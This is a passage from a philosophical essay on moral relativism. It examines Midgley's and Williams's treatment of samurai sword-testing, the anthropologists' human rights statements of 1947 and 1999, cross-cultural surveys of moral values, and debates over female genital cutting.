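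One kind of relativism, which Williams called vulgar relativism, does fail along with isolationism. It claims that "right" means "right for a given society" and concludes that it is wrong to judge another society's values. This conclusion contradicts the claim, because it says that judging other societies is wrong for everybody. Midgley similarly points out that isolationists are angry with people who despise or oppress other cultures, and believe that such oppression is really wrong. They could say instead that only their own society disapproves of it, but then they would have no complaint against a society of conquerors that didn't.

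### Whether the killings were a custom or a crime

Midgley assumed that the samurai's society accepted his test. In *philosopher Mary Midgley on tsujigiri* (2016), an online discussion among specialists on Japan, the historian Jordan Sand objected that she had made a single word stand for a whole culture. The specialists agreed that such killings happened, but several described them as crimes. Luke Roberts remembered seeing the word "tsujigiri" mostly in documents about the early seventeenth century, which expressed outrage at lawless ruffians. Chris Drake dated a ban to 1602, just before the Tokugawa family became shoguns, Japan's military rulers. Under their rule, the authorities paraded an offender on a horse and then executed him. Reference works also list a ban in 1597 and further laws in the 1740s.

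Sand summarises a Japanese account of killings in 1648, though he couldn't establish when it was written. While the shogun was away in Kyoto, his retainers cut down townspeople night after night, and the city magistrates struggled to stop them. A senior official then had someone tell the retainers that the killings showed their ignorance of how a warrior should behave, and that they would all share the blame for any more. The killings stopped at once. If the account is accurate, the official condemned the killings by the samurai's own standards.

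But some of the killers were men of high rank. In the same discussion, the historian Daniel Botsman retold a story about Tokugawa Mitsukuni, a member of the ruling family. When Mitsukuni was young, a friend challenged him to test his sword on an outcast. He was reluctant but felt that his honour was at stake, so he dragged the man out of his hiding place and killed him. He later regretted it deeply. The story may be an invention, but one of Mitsukuni's close companions wrote it down, presumably expecting readers to believe it. An online forum thread, *Tsugijiri*, quotes an encyclopedia of Japanese swords on a sixteenth-century shogun who, according to a later account, often went out at night to kill passers-by, with his blade wrapped in black paper to hide its glint.

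Samurai could also lawfully test swords on the bodies of executed criminals. Sand suspects that people confused this practice with killings in the streets, which might have had many motives, including robbery, revenge and drunkenness. Midgley learned the word in the 1940s from a fellow student, Carmen Blacker, who later became a scholar of Japan. Reports at the time of Japanese soldiers killing prisoners with swords would have made such an ancient custom easy to believe.

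This mistake doesn't affect most of Midgley's reasoning, because her points about praise and mixed cultures don't depend on whether samurai tested their swords on travellers. But it does undermine her example. If Japan's own rulers executed men for these killings, an outsider who condemns the killings today agrees with those rulers, so the two cultures don't clash over them. Sand thinks Aztec human sacrifice or some cases of headhunting would have suited Midgley better, because those societies broadly sanctioned the killing.

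Her mistake even supports her against the isolationists. She warned that crude opinions are a problem because they are crude, whoever forms them. Sand, who teaches in Washington, and other scholars outside Japan used Japanese sources to correct her. If outsiders could never understand another culture, these scholars could not have known that she had misunderstood this one.

### Ways of life that nobody can adopt

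Williams thought relativists were right about samurai, but his reason did not depend on cultures being sealed off from one another. He set out his view in the 1970s in "The Truth in Relativism", and Fricker (2010) examines it in *The Relativism of Blame and Williams' Relativism of Distance*. Williams distinguished two ways people can confront a moral outlook different from their own. The confrontation is real if a group of them could adopt the other outlook, live by it in their actual circumstances without losing their hold on reality or deceiving themselves on a large scale, and make sense of their decision afterwards. Otherwise it is notional. Williams accepted that the difference is one of degree.

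Williams himself used the medieval samurai as an example of a notional confrontation, because "there is no way of living" such a life now. Friends today could buy swords, practise archery and swear loyalty to one of their group, but they would always be acting a part, because they would have no warrior class to belong to and no lord with lands to defend.

Williams concluded that words such as "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" are out of place in notional confrontations. Fricker's explanation is that he thought moral appraisal was mainly for helping people decide how to live. When we ask whether to adopt a neighbour's way of life, it matters whether that way of life is cruel. But none of us can become a samurai, so we have nothing to decide. Williams compared people who judge the whole of history to Kant at the court of King Arthur, disapproving of its injustices. He said only that we need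 not judge the samurai's conduct, whereas relativists usually say that it was right for the samurai.

However, a judgement can be true even if it doesn't help anyone make a decision. A review of an inn that burned down in 1650 won't help anyone choose where to stay, but it may still describe the inn accurately. Lomasky made a similar point about telling the hired killer that he ought not to kill. Fricker adds that appraisal has purposes other than guiding decisions, such as making sense of the past, which greatly interested Williams himself.

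People can also adopt part of a way of life when they can't adopt all of it. Midgley noticed that anyone who persuades us to admire the samurai's discipline also persuades us that discipline has some merit in our own society. People have adopted samurai ideals in this way on a large scale. Benesch (2011), in *Bushido*, studies how the idea of a "way of the warrior" developed in Japan between the mid-nineteenth century and the early 1930s, although the popular view is that the samurai handed it down for centuries. A young man in 1930 could not become a samurai, but he could try to live by what he took to be samurai ideals, and it mattered a great deal whether those ideals were good.

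### A village that exists now

Suppose instead that in a foreign village today, fathers choose their daughters' husbands, and a daughter who refuses may be beaten. Williams thought that practically every confrontation between cultures today is real, so he would let us judge the village. He said it is always "too early or too late" for the usual kind of relativism. Before two peoples meet, neither has any view of the other. Once they have met, they must decide how to deal with each other, and saying that each is right for itself doesn't tell them how. For example, if a daughter escapes to a city in another country and asks to stay, the officials there have to send her back or let her in.

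This seems sensible, but Fricker points out that Williams's test doesn't imply it. She doubts that a group of Western liberals could adopt the moral outlook of a Yemeni village and live by it at home. If they couldn't, the confrontation is notional, even though the village exists today and their government may have dealings with it. The test also puts much more of the past beyond judgment than Williams intended. We could hardly go back to believing that women shouldn't vote, or to feeling ashamed of bare ankles, yet Williams never claimed that we can't judge the Victorians.

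He could give up the test and say that we may judge whoever we have to deal with. That would explain why we can judge the village and not the samurai. But we don't have to deal with the Victorians either, since they are also dead. Neither version puts the boundary where Williams wanted it, between the recent past and the remote past.

### Greek slaves

The most obvious objection to Williams is that people condemn ancient slavery and seem right to do so. Nobody today could adopt the outlook of an ancient Greek slave owner, so a confrontation with that outlook is what Williams calls notional. Yet the philosopher David Wiggins said there is "nothing else to think but that slavery is unjust and insupportable", and few people would exempt ancient Athens from that judgment.

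By 1985 Williams treated justice as a special case, allowing that we can call a past society just or unjust even if we could never live as its members did. This concession has implications beyond justice. If the samurai in Midgley's example spares his own class and kills commoners to test his sword, his conduct is unjust if anything is. It would be odd if we could call it unjust but not brutal.

In 1993 Williams added a historical answer, which Fricker describes. He argued that most Greeks thought slavery was necessary for the political and cultural life of free citizens, but did not think it was just. They saw being enslaved as disastrous bad luck. Since they took slavery for granted, they hardly asked whether it was just. We can say that Greek slavery was unjust, but Williams thought it senseless to insist that the Greeks should have seen it as we do.

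If he is right about the Greeks, we don't contradict most of them when we call slavery unjust, because they had no settled opinion on it. His answer also separates judging a practice from blaming the people who took part in it. Fricker thinks this is the part of his view worth keeping. She proposes that we shouldn't blame someone who couldn't have had the moral thought he needed in his time and place. We can still find his conduct morally lacking, and she suggests that we feel a kind of disappointment in him rather than blame him.

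This excuse is stronger for some people than for others. It applies to some extent to a Greek slave owner who had never heard anyone question slavery, though he already knew how terrible it was to become a slave. It hardly applies to a samurai of the 1650s, because he knew that the penalty for killing a passer-by was death. If the story about Mitsukuni is true, he thought of the moral objection before he drew his sword, and killed the man anyway because he was afraid of losing face.

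### The traveller's family

Both Midgley's imaginary objector and Williams's test treat the samurai's outlook as the outlook of his society. The American philosopher Michele Moody-Adams questioned this assumption in 1997. The traveller belonged to medieval Japan as much as the samurai did, and so did the traveller's family and everyone else who used the road. She argued that we can say the culture approved of the killing only if we suppose that potential victims generally agreed to it. She thought that even traditional societies leave some room for members to criticise what others do, so no society has a single moral outlook that an outsider can infer just from its practices.

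Fricker agrees, but says the test is whether the travellers would have endorsed the practice on reflection, rather than whether they consented to being killed. A burglar may think that burglars belong in prison and still refuse to go there himself. But it is hard to believe that the travellers would have endorsed the practice. Fricker quotes Neil Levy's complaint that if we call the killings permissible in medieval Japan, we let the samurai "dictate what counts as morality for everyone". She compares the samurai with the Sicilian mafia. Nobody thinks that a "mafia culture" makes extortion acceptable in Sicily, because the shopkeepers who pay are obviously Sicilians too.

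Historical evidence from Japan fits her argument well. Besides the laws and the outraged documents, it includes a novel by Kyokutei Bakin, which Glynne Walley described in the discussion that Sand started. In the novel, two high-ranking samurai recover a precious sword and decide to test whether it is genuine. They meet an outcast, scoff at him when he begs for his life, and kill him. The sword turns out to be a fake. Walley says Bakin clearly opposed the practice.

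Williams's own book *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) gives another reason to doubt that any society could have approved of these killings wholeheartedly. He says that people everywhere need to be able to rely on "not being killed or used as a resource", and that any ethical life has to help secure this. A samurai who tests his blade on a traveller does both. Many societies have protected only some of their members. The Greeks, for example, didn't protect their slaves. But the people left out still had the need, and could notice that nobody was meeting it.

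Other cultural differences are much less likely to be cases of the strong preying on the weak. The Greek historian Herodotus tells how Darius, the king of Persia, asked some Greeks what he would have to pay them to eat their fathers' bodies. They said they wouldn't do it for any money. He then asked some Callatiae, an Indian people who ate their dead parents, what they would take to burn them, and they cried out in horror. Each side seems to have endorsed its own custom, and neither custom had a victim who might have objected. Moody-Adams's argument gives little reason to doubt that these were real moral differences, or at least differences in how people thought they should honour the dead.

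Relativists can accept what she says about the samurai by tying morality to smaller groups. Williams, in *Interlude* (1972), had already warned that people may disagree about whether a particular group counts as a society, giving black people in the United States as an example. A relativist could say that the killing was right by the standards of a few warriors and wrong by those of the traveller's family. This is coherent, but it gives an outsider no reason to defer to the warriors. Keeping quiet wouldn't show respect for "the culture", because its members disagree, and the family might have welcomed an outsider's support.

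Moody-Adams's argument depends on someone within the society disagreeing. Darwin's intelligent bees might raise their brothers to believe that a drone has a duty to die in the autumn, and every drone might die believing it. The hive would then have the unanimous moral outlook that Moody-Adams doubts any human society has. An outsider who objected could not claim to speak for the drones. The outsider could point out that the drones believed this only because their sisters had taught them to, but the sisters had learned their own duty in the same way.

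## The anthropologists' statement on human rights of 1947

In 1947 a United Nations commission under Eleanor Roosevelt began drafting a declaration of rights for everyone. The declaration would in effect judge every society, so people who doubted that outsiders could judge a foreign society had a practical reason to speak up. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, asked scholars around the world for their views. The American anthropologist Melville Herskovits asked in reply how the declaration could apply to all human beings if it stated only the values of Western Europe and America.

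That December the journal *American Anthropologist* printed his answer as a statement by the executive board of the American Anthropological Association. The Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* says that he wrote it in a personal capacity, and that it came to represent something like an official position only later. Herskovits thought that "universal human rights" rested on unexamined European and American ideas about individuals and private property, and would end up serving empires. He had reason to worry, because European governments still ruled most of Africa and their officials had long described conquest as a way of improving backward peoples.

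The statement makes three main claims:

1. Individuals develop their personalities through their culture, so anyone who respects individuals must respect cultural differences.
2. Science supports respect for differences between cultures, because "no technique of qualitatively evaluating cultures has been discovered".
3. Standards and values are relative to the culture they come from, so a declaration that grows out of one culture's moral code will apply less well to mankind as a whole.

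Herskovits concluded that the declaration should recognise people's right to live by their own traditions.

### From difference to tolerance

The claim about science doesn't support this conclusion. If no technique can rank cultures, none can rank a tolerant culture above one that enslaves its neighbours. Nobody has a scientific technique for ranking novels either, but it doesn't follow that readers must respect them all.

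Even if no moral code is correct for everyone, people can judge a foreign custom by their own code, as relativists like Harman do. The fact that societies differ therefore doesn't show that no one may judge them. Herskovits needs a further premise, such as that every society ought to tolerate the others. But that premise is itself a judgement about every society, including those whose traditions teach contempt for outsiders. Williams made much the same complaint about vulgar relativism.

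The claim about individuals is a better reason for tolerance. If people can flourish only within a culture, then an empire that destroys a culture harms the people who live in it. This argument assumes that the development of individuals matters everywhere, so it isn't relativist. It also limits tolerance. If we respect a culture because it helps its members flourish, that reason doesn't extend to practices that crush some of them.

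Nazi Germany had surrendered only two and a half years earlier, and Herskovits, the son of Jewish immigrants, did not want to excuse it. The statement says that where a government oppresses its citizens or conquers weaker peoples, underlying cultural values may lead its people to recognize what it is doing and restrain it. On this view, Germans could have opposed the Nazis by appealing to German values.

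Some Germans did resist the Nazis, but appealing to a people's underlying values makes the case against the regime depend on what Germans happened to value. If their underlying values had favoured conquest, the statement would have given nobody grounds to object. The statement also doesn't explain how to tell which values are underlying. An anthropologist who says that the resisters expressed Germany's real values and the Nazis did not has probably already decided which side was right. The anthropologist Julian Steward suspected in 1948 that the passage was a loophole for excluding Germany from the tolerance the statement recommended. He thought anthropologists had to either tolerate everything or fight intolerance in all its forms.

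The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in December 1948, by 48 votes to none with eight abstentions. South Africa was one of the eight. Its new government had begun to impose apartheid, and later defended it as a way for each people to keep its own culture.

### The declaration of 1999

In June 1999 the Association's members adopted a *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights*, which Anthropology News (2014) calls an implicit response to the 1947 statement. By then many anthropologists were campaigning for the indigenous peoples they studied. The declaration starts from the UN's 1948 declaration and from treaties on torture, genocide and discrimination against women. It says that people and groups have a "generic right to realize their capacity for culture", provided they don't diminish the same capacity in others. It also says that the Association has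 a responsibility to protest if a society denies this opportunity to its own members or others.

Nazi Germany clearly violated this right, since the regime murdered whole communities. The right also keeps what was correct in Herskovits's protest against empires, because a colonial school that beat children for speaking their own language would violate it too.

The declaration still moves too quickly from a fact to a duty. It says that all human beings have a capacity for culture, and that knowing this "entails an ethical commitment" to giving everyone an equal opportunity to realise it. But all human beings also have a capacity for cruelty, and nobody thinks they have a right to realise that. Anthropologists single out culture because they think it is worth having. They may well be right, but the fact that everyone is capable of culture doesn't show that it is valuable.

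The 2020 statement is harder to interpret. It describes human rights as inherent in human existence, but says their universality depends at least partly on their "contingency and contextual relativity". It also adds another universal rule, that no jurisdiction ought to impose its own interpretation of these rights on another.

### What sixty societies praise

Anthropologists have evidence on a separate question, how much human moralities differ. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tested the theory that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting property.

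They used ethnographies of 60 societies, chosen at random from within six regions of the world. Two of them read 3,460 paragraphs and marked whether each behaviour appeared as morally good or bad. A third reader, who didn't know the hypothesis, checked the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant, and the three then settled their disagreements. This left 962 observations, and the behaviour counted as good in 961 of them. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired someone who stole openly because it showed that he wasn't afraid of anyone. In seven other paragraphs, the people of Chuuk approve of respecting property.

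No society condemned any of the seven behaviours overall, but for some behaviours the evidence covers few societies. If a proportion *c* of all societies condemned a behaviour, the chance that *n* societies chosen at random would include none that condemned it is (1 − *c*)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when *c* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which gives a rough upper limit on how common condemnation could be.

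| Behaviour | Societies with evidence of approval, out of 60 | Upper limit on the share that condemn it |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 | 5% |
| Helping relatives | 47 | 6% |
| Helping one's group | 44 | 7% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 | 7% |
| Deferring to superiors | 35 | 8% |
| Being brave | 32 | 9% |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 | 28% |

The evidence about dividing disputed resources is therefore weak. Nearly all human societies seem to approve of the others, at least under these broad descriptions.

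But the descriptions are very broad. Taking revenge and forgiving people who apologise both count as reciprocity, so a society that requires a man to kill his brother's murderer could get the same mark as one that requires him to accept an apology. An earlier survey that Curry and colleagues cite found that revenge by a victim's relatives was legitimate in 90 of 168 societies and a moral duty in 38. Societies that respected property also disagreed about who could own what, and some allowed slavery, so returning a runaway slave would count as respecting property.

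The wording of the ethnographies may also have made agreement look greater than it was. The readers counted a mere mention of "property rights" as approval. An ethnographer who calls an act "theft", rather than borrowing without asking, has already implied that it is wrong.

The survey recorded only whether a society approved of a behaviour, not how much it mattered. Curry and colleagues had the impression that some societies put family before group and others did the reverse. Many moral disputes are about such priorities. In a comment on the survey, the American philosopher David Wong gives an example from within Confucianism. Confucius said a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi said a son should follow righteousness, not his father. Both valued family and justice but ranked them differently.

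A survey of seven behaviours also can't detect disagreements about anything else. The psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out in another comment that people everywhere have moral views about sex and the treatment of the dead. Herodotus's Greeks burned their dead parents and his Callatiae ate theirs, but both would have scored well for respecting their parents. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* tries to avoid starting from a modern theory by drawing its categories from lists of acts that people in Mesopotamia, Egypt, Israel and elsewhere believed would bring divine punishment.

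Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the survey to 256 societies by having a computer count words in the ethnographies. They listed words for keeping or violating each of the seven kinds of rule, added related words from a database, and removed mistakes, such as those caused by the anatomical sense of "member". They again found most of the seven values in most societies, with minor differences between regions and between ways of getting food. This makes it less likely that the original 60 societies were unusual. But counting the word "brave" can't show whether people admire brave men or laugh at them, and the words counted are the ethnographers' rather than those of the people they describe.

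Neither study shows which of these things people value for their own sake. A villager may praise helping relatives because he loves them or because he'll need their help when he is old. To find out, a researcher would have to ask whether the villager would still approve if helping them brought him nothing. The studies also provide little support for the claim that all rational beings would come to share basic values. All 256 societies consist of human beings, and Street would expect creatures with a common evolutionary history to value many of the same things.

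### Poisoning a well by accident

A smaller experiment found more disagreement. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) compared eight small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers, herders and people who live by growing food in gardens, with two Western ones. People judged stories about acts such as hitting someone, stealing and poisoning a well. The researchers varied whether the person in the story acted deliberately and whether circumstances might excuse him.

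Societies differed greatly in how much importance they gave to intention, and for some acts intention made no difference. According to Medical Xpress (2016), all ten societies gave some weight to intentions and circumstances, and the two Western ones gave them more than the others did. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the Western pattern may reflect norms that developed fairly recently. A post on the Cognition and Culture site sensibly adds that taking intentions into account could be universal even if people do it in different ways.

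Some of the variation may come from what people pay attention to. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* describes an experiment on Yasawa Island in Fiji, where people customarily treat others' minds as opaque. Indigenous Fijians there judged accidental harms more harshly than Fijians of Indian descent or North Americans did. But drawing attention to the character's thoughts affected the islanders' answers more than anyone else's. Perhaps they don't usually consider what the person was thinking, in which case at least part of the disagreement is about which facts to look at.

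People may also be answering two questions at once when they judge a wrong. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, studied how people in Madagascar think about incest. The Malagasy believe that it brings catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related, and that the whole community must repair the damage. They seem to ignore intention here, but they understand its importance when they discuss other wrongs, and Astuti and Bloch argue that they understand it in the case of incest too. In their view, the Malagasy are considering both who is to blame and, more anxiously, what incest would mean for society.

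We therefore learn more about blame than about final values from these experiments. A well poisoned by accident kills just as many people as one poisoned on purpose, so villagers who judge the two acts alike may care about the same deaths as we do. Their disagreement with us about blame still matters a great deal for the person who poisoned the well by accident.

### Parents who have their daughters cut

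People who share most of their values can have serious moral disputes, as the controversy over female genital cutting shows. The practice ranges from a prick or nick to removing the clitoris and labia and closing most of the wound. UNICEF estimated in 2024 that more than 230 million living girls and women had undergone it. A 2006 World Health Organization study of 28,393 women giving birth in six African countries found that babies whose mothers had the most extensive form were about 55 per cent more likely to die around the time of birth than babies of uncut mothers. The increase for the least extensive form was 15 per cent, which could have been due to chance.

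Some of the best-known critics of female genital cutting come from communities that practise it. The Egyptian doctor Nawal El Saadawi described how adults seized her from her bed and cut her when she was six, and how she then saw her mother among them. She also objected to Europeans and Americans who used the practice as proof that Africans and Arabs were uniquely barbaric. In 2024 Gambian legislators rejected a bill to lift the country's ban after Gambian women who had been cut campaigned against the bill. But the Sierra Leonean American anthropologist Fuambai Ahmadu chose to undergo excision as an adult when she joined a women's society, and she defends the practice. An outsider who wants to defer to "the culture" will therefore find that its members disagree, as Moody-Adams would expect.

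The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that many parents continue to have their daughters cut because the daughters couldn't marry otherwise. Suppose parents value a daughter's marriage at 10 and count the cutting as a harm of 4. If they have her cut, she can marry, and the result is worth 10 − 4 = 6. If they leave her uncut and only a proportion *q* of families would accept her, the result is worth 10*q* on average, which is better only if *q* is more than 0.6. When hardly anybody accepts uncut brides, a family that stops alone does worse, although all families would prefer it if everyone stopped, since each would then get 10 instead of 6.

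On this account, the parents have much the same final values as their critics, and they need an agreement with their neighbours. In 1997, after taking classes with an organisation called Tostan, women in the Senegalese village of Malicounda Bambara announced that they would give up cutting. A local imam, Demba Diawara, pointed out that villages which intermarried had to decide together. He went from village to village to discuss it, and in 1998 thirteen villages made a joint pledge.

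But marriage can't be the whole explanation. In 2015, Charles Efferson, Sonja Vogt and colleagues reported on a study of 45 communities in Sudan. If Mackie's account were complete, nearly all families in each community would cut their daughters, or hardly any would. Instead, the share of families who did so varied across communities, with almost every proportion in between. Some parents may value cutting for reasons that would remain if the marriage market changed.

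### What outsiders can say to the parents

The American philosopher Richard Rorty thought that outsiders should stop looking for an argument that any rational person would have to accept. In a 1993 lecture, *Human Rights, Rationality, and Sentimentality*, he said that we can justify our belief in human rights only by our own standards, and that we spread it best by telling sad and sentimental stories. In his view, people who mistreat strangers can usually reason well enough, but they think of the strangers as not quite human, and stories about a stranger's mother or daughter can change that.

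On Rorty's view, a critic can call genital cutting wrong without claiming that this follows from reason itself, and can ask people to read El Saadawi. Reading her might move a father who has never imagined what his daughter will go through. But a mother who was cut herself already knows that it hurts, and probably doesn't regard her daughter as less than human. Ahmadu's account of joining the women's society could also win sympathy. Rorty would say that we have to choose between such stories by the standards we already have. That may be enough to justify the judgement to ourselves, but using the stories to change the parents' feelings isn't the same as justifying it to them.

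Gibbard, who imagined the coherent Caligula, gives argument a larger role. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), he holds that someone who calls an act wrong is expressing norms that she accepts. When she says it to other people, she also asks them to give her judgement some weight, which is fair only if she is prepared to give weight to theirs. People who treat each other's judgements this way form a community of judgement, which may be a small sect or most of humanity. If outsiders start from norms so different that nothing she says could count with them, she can keep her own norm and make what Gibbard calls a parochial judgement, one that claims no authority over those who reject the norm.

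A Swedish nurse and a Somali mother who disagree about cutting a six-year-old girl don't have very different values. Both want her to be healthy and to have friends, so the nurse can expect the mother to listen when she talks about bleeding and infection. The nurse should also listen when the mother explains how the neighbours treat uncut girls. Suppose the mother accepts all the medical evidence and still thinks that belonging to the community of adult women is worth the injury. The nurse may then have to regard her own ranking of these values as parochial, but she can still refuse to take part and can support a law against the practice. However, both women are deciding for the girl who would be cut, and she isn't yet a full member of anyone's community of judgement.

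The American philosopher David Velleman argues in *Foundations for Moral Relativism* (2013) that there is no universal morality. People need to make sense to one another before they can do anything together, so each community settles on shared ways of acting, and people's reasons depend on them. Where female genital cutting is customary, an uncut woman may puzzle her neighbours so much that they don't know how to treat her. But Velleman thinks we can compare local moralities by how well they help people understand one another and live together.

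By that test, the villages in Senegal may have improved. If women can't tell their husbands or daughters that they are in pain, the people closest to them don't fully understand them, and Tostan's classes gave women a chance to discuss it openly. But mutual understanding is probably not what matters most here. In a village with strict ranks, everyone may understand perfectly well what role a girl is supposed to fill and why they expect her to undergo genital cutting.

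Wong's account gives outsiders more grounds for judging a morality. In *Natural Moralities* (2006), he argues that several moralities can be adequate, but that human needs and the purposes of morality rule out many others. An adequate morality has to help people cooperate and offer individuals an ideal of a worthwhile life that brings some order to their conflicting motives. Wong also holds that it mustn't depend on falsehoods to justify subordinating some people's interests to those of others.

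In some communities, people believe that a baby will die if its head touches the clitoris during birth. World Health Organization figures suggest that genital cutting makes a baby's death more likely, so a practice that depends on this belief fails Wong's test, however many people accept it. An outsider can explain this to the parents by appealing to their concern for their children. An adult woman's informed choice to be cut is much less likely to fail the test, because an adequate morality might value belonging more highly than most Western liberals do.

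Wong also thinks we should try to stay on good terms with people whose moralities differ from ours, which sometimes means accepting less than we want. A hospital in Seattle considered such a compromise in 1996. Its staff had asked pregnant Somali refugees whether they wanted their sons circumcised, and some asked for their daughters to be circumcised as well. The doctors proposed a small nick that would remove no tissue, and only for girls old enough to agree to it, because they feared that the families would otherwise arrange something far worse. The hospital dropped the plan after protests, but it went on circumcising baby boys, who lose tissue and are too young to agree. Anyone who opposed the nick would have to explain to the girls' mothers why the hospital should treat boys and girls differently.
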